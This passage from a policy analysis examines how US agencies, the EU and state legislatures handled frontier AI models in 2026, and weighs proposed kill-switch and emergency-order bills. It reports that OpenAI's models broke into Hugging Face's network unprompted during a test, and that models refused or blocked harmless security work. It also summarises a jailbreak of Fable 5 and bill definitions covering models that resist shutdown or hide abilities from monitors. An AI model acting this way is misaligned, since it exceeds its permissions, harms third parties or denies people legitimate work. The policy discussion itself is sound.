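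Congress legislated fastest on the year 2000 bug, in 1998, when the problem had a fixed deadline and the agencies agreed on a small change to existing powers. It acted much later on stablecoins, after the market had grown and large parts of the industry wanted legal certainty. The recombinant DNA bills of 1977 and 1978 were far more ambitious, the scientists they would have regulated opposed them, and the danger was starting to look smaller. In these five cases, the affected industry's support seems to have mattered more than how frightening the technology first appeared, though five cases are too few to establish a rule.

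### Where the likeness to AI fails

AI changes much faster than most of these technologies did. Fredrickson complained that the NIH guidelines stayed practically frozen for two and a half years while the science advanced. Only about two months separated Mythos Preview from Fable 5, which the Commerce Department restricted within days. Agencies with borrowed powers have sped up too, but NIH benefited from moving slowly, because its scientists could learn from several years of experiments with largely the same methods before they relaxed the rules. A good safety record with one AI model is weaker evidence about the next, which may be able to do things the first could not.

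Biologists also needed NIH's money. The leading AI developers get most of theirs from investors and customers, so research grants don't give the government the same control over them. Defence contracts are the nearest equivalent, but Anthropic refused the military's terms.

The small number of frontier developers makes informal pressure easier. NIH had to influence many laboratories, while officials in Washington can call the heads of all the leading American AI companies in an afternoon. In this respect AI most resembles Libra, which depended on a few well-known companies that all wanted good relations with regulators. But Libra's partners could leave and keep their main business, whereas a frontier developer that stops releasing models has little else to sell. It may therefore resist a long delay more strongly than Visa resisted the senators.

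Open models are more like PGP, because people abroad can keep their copies however much Washington pressures developers. But PGP ran on ordinary home computers, while the largest open models need expensive chips. Governments can still restrict those chips, which gives them some control over open models that they never had over encryption software.

Of the five precedents, the year 2000 bug is the least similar to a surprise AI capability. Everyone knew when it would occur, and a bank could set a test system's clock forward to see what broke. Examiners could then ask every bank for the results. No comparable test can show a bank all the flaws that the next model will find in its software.

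## What goes wrong when oversight is improvised and divided

In August 2026 five Democratic senators asked the Trump administration who decides whether a developer may release, export or keep selling a frontier model. In their U.S. Senate letter (2026) to six officials, including the Secretary of State and the National Cyber Director, they also asked about the roles of seven agencies and offices.

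Divided responsibility is normal in Washington. According to *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, an academic article on how US agencies make policy together, the average law delegates authority to almost three executive agencies. In 2026, unusually, Congress had given none of the agencies involved authority over frontier models, so each agency's role depended on its older powers and on whom its officials knew. Some of the year's failures came from this division, but others came from haste, secrecy or political quarrels, which could also have occurred under a single agency.

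### Unequal treatment

The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in June but left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alone. Krikorian reports in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated multi-step cyberattack in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in three. Ten attempts are too few to rank models with such similar scores, and both tested models were older than the ones Commerce restricted. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, which gave Commerce a plausible reason to single it out. The case against Fable 5 is weaker if Anthropic is right that the jailbreak exposed only capabilities that other models already had.

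Two weeks later, White House officials were worried about GPT-5.6, but DW notes that they asked OpenAI to limit its release rather than ordering it to. The difference may partly reflect the companies' behavior, since an official told Axios that Anthropic had declined to pause its models. A government can reasonably ask first and give an order only if the company refuses, but a developer's restrictions then depend on its willingness to cooperate as well as on the danger. The senators wanted to know how the administration would treat companies with comparable models consistently.

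Agencies also contradicted each other about Anthropic. The Defense Department was removing the company's products from its systems while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was closely following a rollout in which large banks planned to use Mythos. Both positions can make sense, because a bank that wants to check its software has no reason to care whether a model's terms prohibit autonomous weapons. The Defense Department's designation is harder to reconcile with the President's remarks. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that Trump said after the G7 summit in June that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat. The export order stayed in force until the end of that month, and the designation has remained in place since.

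One apparent contradiction involved a single agency, BIS, which administers the controls on both chips and models. Just Security reports that Dean Ball, the former White House AI adviser, called the export order "baffling" because the administration had been willing to loosen controls on advanced chips for China.

### One company's report

Amazon's chief executive told Bessent about the Fable 5 jailbreak on a Thursday, and Commerce sent its order the next afternoon. Anthropic said the same day that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The head of BIS later testified that the government had done its own evaluation, but the administration has published neither that evaluation nor Amazon's report.

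Amazon's interests make the report harder to judge. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) calls Amazon a competitor of Anthropic and argues that when private, unvalidated claims decide public outcomes, industry has already captured the government. Amazon develops its own models, but it also owns part of Anthropic, supplies its computing power and sells access to its models. A shutdown could cost Amazon money, which is some reason to take its warning seriously. Its researchers had also told Anthropic first. No public evidence shows that Amazon acted in bad faith, but an independent check would have made its motives much less important.

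Officials had no agreed way to measure how serious the jailbreak was. At the end of June Anthropic proposed one, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take a user beyond what existing tools can do?
- For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
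- How easily can someone find or learn the technique?

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first question, because weaker models found the same flaws. It might score higher on the third and fourth, because the user essentially asked Fable 5 to read some code and fix it. So even with an agreed scale, officials would have had to decide how much each answer mattered. The scale would also have been written largely by the companies whose products they were judging.

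The government gave different reasons for its order, and each implied a different way to get the order lifted. Commerce warned in its letter that foreign military intelligence might get the models, a risk Anthropic could reduce by vetting its customers. David Sacks blamed the jailbreak, which Anthropic could try to fix. An unnamed official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic could do little to speed up that work.

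This way of making decisions may also discourage companies from reporting problems. Leicht and Phillips-Robins call the danger "governance by streetlight", in which officials act on what they happen to see and miss whatever a developer conceals. A company that found dangerous biological abilities in its next model might hesitate to tell a government that had just shut down a competitor's product. Amazon was reporting on someone else's model, so its example is little evidence of whether developers will report on their own.

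### Defenders and allies

Export rules let Commerce control where the models went, but gave it no simple way to separate attackers from people who repair software. On the Sunday after the order, security experts led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, published an open letter asking the government to lift it. They addressed the letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, according to SC Media. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that the signatories included executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, and thought the order hurt defenders more than attackers. By Tuesday nearly 150 security leaders had signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

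The experience of Mozilla, where Krikorian is chief technology officer, gives some idea of what defenders stood to lose. Its Firefox team used early access to Mythos Preview to fix 271 bugs in a single release. By late May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, but developers had patched only 97 of those flaws. This suggests that defenders lacked people to check and write patches more than they lacked newly found flaws. Losing the newest models for eighteen days may therefore have done less damage than the letter's signatories feared, especially as Anthropic kept its other models online.

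Stamos also worried about the longer term, telling Axios that officials had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". An incident in July lends this some support. During an internal test, OpenAI's models broke into a company's network without being told to. The Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026) identifies the victim as Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The senators wrote that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the break-in because American models refused too much of the work. But the June order may not have caused those refusals. Anthropic launched Fable 5 three days before the order and had already set it to block many harmless security requests.

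Foreign politicians were alarmed at losing access. Nolan (2026) collected many of their comments in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Al Carns, a British MP, said hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, and Édouard Philippe, a former prime minister, both warned that others could cut off a country that relied on their technology. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* describes similar alarm in Canada and the Netherlands.

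Most of these politicians were calling for something Europe had already begun. On 3 June, nine days before the order, the European Commission had proposed measures to build up Europe's own chips, cloud services and AI. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* argued that the immediate harm was probably limited and correctly predicted that Washington would restore access. It also pointed out that Europe was used to waiting, since the EU had received Mythos about two months after the first American organisations.

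The lasting damage to American influence is uncertain. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later. RUSI expects poorer countries in particular to turn to open models, many of them Chinese. The senators noted that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the suspension, but Chinese labs also released two strong open models around that time, which gave investors another reason to buy. Europe would still find it difficult to leave American suppliers. Nolan cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

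### Models that agencies could not reach

The June order on voluntary testing and the Commerce letter mainly covered models that developers were about to release or had just released. The break-in at Hugging Face happened before that stage. Helen Toner, who heads a technology research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told Axios that company insiders could misuse an unreleased model, or that it could leak to an adversary. She suggested assessing each company's most capable models every few months, whether or not it planned to sell them. She argued that tests tied to a launch date would face commercial pressure to finish quickly.

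Open models were out of reach for a different reason, which is that their developers had published the weights. While Anthropic's models were offline, anyone could download two Chinese open models, Kimi K2.7-Code and GLM-5.2. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research company FAR.AI, told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". Krikorian does not claim that the two Chinese models matched Mythos, and he accepts that an export control can gain time. How much time depends on how far behind the open models are.

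Concentrating on the newest closed models can also distract officials from simpler problems. RUSI gives the example of a Chinese state-sponsored group that in late 2025 automated most of an operation against about 30 targets, using a model already on sale and software the group had built around it. Agencies could have frustrated some attacks like this by getting organisations to use better passwords and access controls, which requires no power over any AI developer.

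### Suspicions of favouritism

Many critics suspect that personal relationships decided how the government treated each company. Rasser writes that outcomes depended on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number". He recalls that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, had called Anthropic's chief executive "a liar" on social media. He thinks an objective observer could reasonably conclude that animosity influenced the June order.

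In the Defense Department dispute, a federal judge found that officials had punished Anthropic for its criticism, although the appeals court reviewing the second designation disagreed that speech had caused it. No court has made a similar finding about the Commerce order, and no public document shows that Lutnick acted out of hostility to the company. Amazon's access to Bessent is well documented, but access alone does not prove favouritism, and other companies called officials too.

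Secrecy makes these suspicions hard to confirm or dispel. Commerce and Anthropic settled the June dispute in private talks, and Anthropic made several promises in the settlement. The senators asked what legal authority officials have when they tell a developer to change a model, even informally, and how they record such demands. Without a record, a competitor can't tell whether it would get the same terms, and a government that had treated everyone fairly would have trouble proving it. RUSI argues that developers are also easier to pressure when each negotiates alone, because a company that has already lost government business is in a poor position to refuse the next request.

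### Too few specialists

Rasser puts CAISI's staff at roughly 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that a properly equipped centre would need about $84 million a year. Leicht and Phillips-Robins consider CAISI the government's deepest source of AI expertise and say most other agencies badly lack that expertise.

Dividing the work makes this shortage worse, because the Treasury, the NSA, CISA and CAISI all need people who understand frontier models and must compete with the developers to hire them. But more staff might not have changed the June decision, since by Anthropic's account CAISI's testers thought well of the safeguards that Commerce found inadequate.

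### What several agencies can do better than one

In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), law professors Freeman and Rossi examine why Congress so often gives several agencies parts of the same job. They found that agencies duplicate work and quarrel over jurisdiction, companies face conflicting demands, and each agency can blame another when something goes wrong. They also list advantages of having several agencies, which bring different kinds of expertise, compete to find better answers and can make up for one another's failures. If the agency responsible for offshore drilling neglects safety, for example, a Coast Guard inspection may still catch the problem.

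The events of 2026 partly support these advantages. Financial supervisors understood that a bank can bring down its own payment system by rushing a patch. A general AI agency might easily have missed that risk. The Treasury briefed the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, while CISA was short of staff and had no permanent director. If Congress had made CISA solely responsible for AI and hacking, there might have been no other agency ready to act that week.

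Divided authority can also make it harder for an industry to capture its regulator, because a company has to win over several agencies. Freeman and Rossi warn that it can have the opposite effect when companies can play agencies against each other. After the 2008 financial crisis, they note, large banks appealed to the Treasury and the Federal Reserve and seem to have weakened the FDIC's efforts to modify mortgages and deal with failing banks. The protection also depends on agencies needing each other's agreement. In June BIS could restrict a model without another agency's agreement, so anyone who wanted a restriction had to persuade only BIS or the officials above it.

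Merging agencies might not solve these problems. Freeman and Rossi cite the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created in 2002 by combining activities from more than 40 agencies. Disputes over drug trafficking and immigration continued after the merger. Freeman and Rossi therefore prefer better coordination, though they mostly studied agencies that Congress had deliberately given related tasks. The agencies that dealt with Mythos had no such instructions, so they had no statute defining where one agency's role ended and another's began.

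### How agencies coordinated in 2026

| Tool | Use in the United States in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The June order tells the NSA's director to consult CISA and White House officials before designating a model | The designations are not public, so outsiders cannot judge the effect |
| Memoranda between agencies | No public memorandum sets out who responds to a jailbreak | Companies called the officials they knew |
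| Joint rules or guidance | CISA, the NSA and the renamed CAISI issued guidance on model testing in October | Detailed advice that developers may ignore |
| A lead agency | The Treasury leads the clearinghouse for software flaws, with help from CISA and the Defense Department | Announced within six weeks and soon receiving reports |
| Coordination by the White House | Two offices handled GPT-5.6; a task force under the Director of National Intelligence began work in October | A staged release of GPT-5.6; the task force is due to report by early February 2027 |

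The clearinghouse produced the clearest early result. It had a named leader, a deadline and a practical task that few people opposed. It is still unknown how well it gets flaws patched, but software makers at least knew which department was in charge.

Consultation was weakest on the binding decision, where it could have mattered most. The June order requires consultation for a voluntary procedure, but BIS sent its binding letter to Anthropic without an interagency review. Freeman and Rossi describe much stronger forms of consultation. Under the Endangered Species Act, an agency planning a major project must consult the government's wildlife experts. The agency can reject their advice, but it may then lose in court or face penalties, so the advice often works almost like a veto. Commerce had no comparable obligation to respond to its own testers before it acted.

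BIS could still have asked other agencies for their views. *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip* reports that most joint policymaking in the US government is voluntary. But voluntary coordination takes time and goodwill, and officials had given themselves about a day.

Joint rules are the most open of these tools, because agencies normally have to publish a draft and answer comments. Freeman and Rossi's main example is a car rule issued jointly by the environmental and road-safety agencies, which had separate powers over emissions and fuel economy. No such rule on frontier models appeared in 2026. Agencies would first have needed statutory powers that they could combine, and a joint rule would still have come too late for June. Memoranda are quicker, but Freeman and Rossi found that agencies often don't publish them, so one on jailbreaks may exist without the public or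 developers knowing.

### Failures that one agency would repeat

If a single US agency had held all the powers used on frontier models in 2026, under the same laws and President, its head would have found it hard to exclude Anthropic as a security risk while following plans for banks to use the company's models. Amazon would have had one obvious place to report the jailbreak. Anthropic would have dealt with fewer officials. It says it worked with two White House offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies over ten weeks that spring, but those contacts did not prevent the June dispute.

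The agency would probably still have had the same export law, which fits online services poorly, and no more power over a Chinese developer. It could have hidden its reasons just as easily. Putting experts closer to the decision might have helped, but BIS and CAISI already belonged to the same department.

Agencies acting largely alone made similar mistakes in other cases. The Defense Department announced its decision to designate Anthropic before it wrote the justification. In Italy, a critic of the order against ChatGPT said the privacy authority had not explained why the order was urgent.

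## What an explicit AI mandate changes

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the European Union already had an office with an explicit AI mandate, and California had a frontier AI law in force. Neither played much visible part in the response. The European AI Office could not yet use its enforcement powers, and California's law relies mainly on disclosure.

### The EU AI Office

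The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The strictest rules cover models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk. Developers must test these models, secure them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). EU lawmakers postponed some of the Act's other rules that year but left this date unchanged.

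Articles 88 to 94 of the Act let the Commission intervene in stages. It can first demand documents. If these don't show whether a developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself, appoint outside experts and ask for access to the source code. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* counts these among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over frontier AI.

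The Commission can then ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin quoted in The Next Web, points out that a developer can also be fined just for blocking an evaluation. Developers can challenge the Commission's decisions in EU courts. The Act sets no deadline for the Commission to act and no limit on how long a restriction may last.

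The Next Web reports that the EU asked for access to Mythos for months before Anthropic agreed in June. If its powers had been in force, the AI Office could have threatened a fine, but it might still not have got access. The Act covers models that a developer places on the EU market, so Anthropic could have argued that the Act did not cover a model it kept from European customers. After 12 June, US export law would also have required Anthropic to get a licence before letting European officials test Mythos 5 or Fable 5, and an EU mandate could not have overridden that requirement.

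The Commission has since held talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about cyber incidents involving their models, according to The Next Web. It is not publicly known to have opened a formal evaluation of Mythos, Fable 5 or a later model from either company, or to have ordered any changes. The powers are four months old, so this is weak evidence of how the Commission will use them.

The Act may have influenced Anthropic even before anyone could enforce it, though Anthropic also had its own reasons for caution. Anthropic had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which recommends releasing risky models in stages and to vetted users. Mondaq's *New era of compliance in the EU for large general-purpose AI models* notes that Anthropic released Mythos this way.

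### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety policies, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Every three months, they must also send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models.

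New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and shortens the usual reporting deadline to 72 hours. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, so New York has given its AI mandate to the agency that supervises its banks and insurers. Illinois legislators passed a similar bill, SB 315, in 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the Illinois bill is the only one of the three to require outside audits.

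California and New York cannot stop a release under these laws. New York's legislature originally voted to prohibit developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state dropped that rule when it brought the law closer to California's.

The incident reports would not have helped much in June. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident involves either actual harm, such as an injury after a developer loses control of a model, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows increased risk. A jailbreak that makes a model find software flaws fits neither description. The break-in at Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests would probably not have counted as a loss of control either, because nobody was hurt. The quarterly summaries could have been more useful, since a developer may learn what a model can do while using it internally. But they go to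 a state emergency office, and no rule requires that office to pass them to the Treasury or CISA.

### A kill switch for incidents

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on 23 July. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the operator earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Companies would have to be able to suspend individual users, cut off all access or shut down a system. The Department of Homeland Security would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving its users to an earlier version.

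The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, order such measures after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. These incidents include a model resisting shutdown, hiding an ability from a monitoring system, pursuing a goal nobody intended, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically.

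This bill deals with models that escape their developers' control. Its definition of a covered incident would not clearly include Mythos Preview, which alarmed officials because it was good at what people asked it to do, or the Fable 5 jailbreak, in which a model obeyed a user. The bill also requires an incident to have happened already, so the Secretary could not act on a warning from a testing laboratory.

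Lieu and Moran's AI kill switch bill might not even cover the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed two days before they introduced it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The break-in began during a test and involved an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that the test no longer counted as a test once the model entered another company's network, but the model would still be unreleased.

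### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a broader bill in the House on the same day, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), with Democrat Lori Trahan among its five original cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main duties. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident could be an attack by someone using the model, so the bill covers misuse as well as loss of control.

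The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. It would take effect immediately and lapse after 45 days at most. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary would have to show adequate evidence at the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only after a new finding on the current facts. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it.

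These rules would have considerably improved the June process by giving Anthropic a written reason and a list of conditions, and Congress a copy of the order within three days. But no court could review a provisional order before the Secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. The June controls lasted 18 days, and an order of the same length under the FRONTIER Act could begin and end without any judge deciding whether the evidence justified it.

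The bill also leaves unclear whether the Secretary could restrict a model whose abilities other models share. A catastrophic risk must involve help that is "not publicly available", so Anthropic could cite its tests of other models. But a separate exemption for public information counts only sources "other than a foundation model". A Commerce lawyer could read that as a sign that Congress did not want one model's abilities to excuse another's. A court would probably have to settle the question, unless Congress rewrote the definition first.

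The bill would bar anyone in the federal government, including the President, from limiting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except under the bill itself. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason, perhaps including an informal request like the one to OpenAI over GPT-5.6. But a Commerce Secretary could give a different reason for an export order, as Howard Lutnick did when he cited foreign military intelligence. The developer would then have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

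Most of the bill deals with routine oversight. At least every six months, the largest developers would have to hire a licensed assessor, independent of the AI industry, to examine their safety measures, including how they use unreleased models. If newly discovered abilities made an earlier assessment wrong, the assessor would have seven days to tell the government. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. Unlike California's law, the bill would count any loss of control as a reportable incident, even if nobody was hurt.

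This would give the government a much better chance of hearing about the next model like Mythos before the public does, though not soon. Commerce would have 180 days to write the rules for assessors, and once the first suitable assessor was licensed, developers would have up to a year to hire one. The emergency powers have no waiting period, so the Secretary might be able to stop a model well before assessors could supply good evidence about it.

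### Review at release and regular assessments

Rasser, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, wants Congress to turn CAISI into an independent agency. It would review each frontier model for 30 days before release and publish unclassified findings. If someone reported a serious threat after release, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim. It could then issue a temporary order, which would lapse unless the agency justified it in writing within 30 days.

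Under Rasser's proposal, the remedy would depend on the danger. A narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and monitoring, while a dangerous ability behind weak safeguards could justify limiting access. He says the short deadline is workable because the agency would only check a specific claim against test results it already had. CAISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, so it could plausibly have done this in June. The 30-day review would have been less likely to prevent the dispute, because researchers often find jailbreaks only after a model is on sale.

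Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar proposal earlier in June. Axios reports that he called for mandatory tests and audits, and for the government to have the power to block or reverse a release if outside assessors found unacceptable risks. As a large developer, Anthropic could afford tests that might burden a smaller competitor.

Helen Toner has proposed regular assessments about every three months, which would avoid making a model's release the main checkpoint. She told Axios that outside audits and legal liability were also necessary, and that companies should be responsible for avoiding unreasonable risks. Her schedule may suit the technology better than the FRONTIER Act's six-month interval because new models appear so quickly. But assessments would only give the government a warning, and someone would still need the legal power to act on a bad result.

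| Proposal | Trigger | Evidence required | Who decides | Length of an order | Court review | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has already occurred | A determination by the Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, through CISA | No limit stated | D.C. Circuit, on a petition within 60 days | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | A preliminary determination, then a written finding | Commerce Secretary | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | Federal trial court in Washington, after a final order | Introduced in the House; revised text not yet published |
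| Rasser's agency | A planned release, or a credible and acute threat | Independent validation and a written finding | A new independent agency | Temporary, with written reasons due in 30 days | Yes | Proposed in an essay |
| Amodei's proposal | An assessment that finds unacceptable risk | Mandatory outside tests | The government | Not stated by Axios | Not stated by Axios | Proposed publicly |
| Toner's proposal | A regular date, such as every quarter | Company tests and outside audits | A technically capable agency would oversee companies | No order proposed | Liability claims | Proposed publicly |

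### Prospects in Congress

Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, although members can reintroduce them. Lieu said in November that Congress could pass his bill in the remaining weeks. In September, Republican Senator John Kennedy said that passing an AI bill then would probably be impossible (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). He was seeking quick approval for a different kill switch, which companies would control instead of the government.

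*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes a third approach, a federal programme to evaluate and monitor AI systems. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked for a vote on it. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before the November election, and President Trump dismissed the need for urgent regulation.

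People who want AI regulation disagree about whether federal law should override state law. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the bill would stop states from adding their own duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, and names the California, New York and Illinois measures as its targets. An earlier draft would have blocked state rules for three years. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called that a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

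In November Trahan published a revised summary that would let states keep stronger protections, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu also opposes a federal law that would limit how far states can go, and in January he will join the leadership of a House with a Democratic majority. The revised approach therefore has a better chance in the House than the original, but it still needs the support of the Senate and of a President who has preferred voluntary agreements.

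### Arguments over a dedicated regulator

Johnson objects that heavy rules could "smother American innovation". Rasser replies that much of a 30-day review could happen while developers run their own tests, and that companies can plan for a fixed delay but not for a sudden shutdown. He also thinks a government review could help sell American models abroad, as FedRAMP approval helped sell cloud services to US agencies. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because cloud companies have long complained that FedRAMP approval is slow. A 30-day delay would also hold up security teams that want to use a new model to repair software. Regular assessments inside companies would cause less delay, since developers would not have to wait for each one before releasing a model.

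A single regulator could come to depend on the companies it oversees for information and staff. To reduce this risk, Rasser recommends funding the agency from taxes instead of industry fees, using several competing evaluators and restricting officials' moves to and from industry. The FRONTIER Act has weaker protection in one respect, because developers would choose and hire their own assessors. An assessor may hesitate to call a large client's models dangerous for fear of losing the client. The government could order another assessment or revoke an assessor's licence, but only if it noticed the problem.

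The two House bills would do little to keep politicians out of these decisions. They give the final say to cabinet secretaries, whom the President can dismiss. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary, who signed the June letter, could overrule the bill's new under secretary for AI security. Rasser's agency would have leaders with fixed terms, but these may offer limited protection because the Supreme Court has strengthened the President's power to remove agency heads in recent years. Rules on evidence and written reasons may be more reliable, because a judge can enforce them whoever holds the office.

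No proposal deals well with models that the US government cannot shut down. Maldonado argues in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that a shutdown power works fully only when a company runs the model on its own servers. Governments would have to evaluate open models before their developers publish the weights, and might need sanctions to influence foreign developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order restricting a model would also cover modified versions, but this would do little to stop someone abroad who had already downloaded a copy.

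Maldonado therefore thinks officials should have to show that an ability is not already available elsewhere before they restrict an American model. This would prevent restrictions that harm American users without making anyone safer. But the requirement could rule out useful delays if applied strictly. If one obscure open model had a weaker form of the same ability, the government might be unable to restrict a much more capable and popular product for the few weeks defenders needed to patch their software.

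Existing agencies could also improve their procedures without a new regulator. Maldonado suggests written notice, time to fix a problem, an appeal and a common scale for rating jailbreaks, and the administration could adopt all of these itself. She also wants Congress to write the June executive order's voluntary approach into law. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners. It also proposes research centres as assessors, which would not depend on developers' money because their contracts restrict outside work.

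These changes would be quicker than creating an agency and would keep decisions about banks with people who understand banks. They would have helped in June, when Anthropic did not know what it had to do to get the order lifted. But a better procedure cannot give an agency a power that its statute does not grant. If remote use of a model is not an export, BIS cannot lawfully restrict it, however clearly it explains its reasons. An administration can also abandon its procedures in an emergency. Congress could solve both problems by giving an existing agency a narrow power over frontier models and leaving the other regulators' work largely unchanged. The FRONTIER Act would do something close to this with the Commerce Department.
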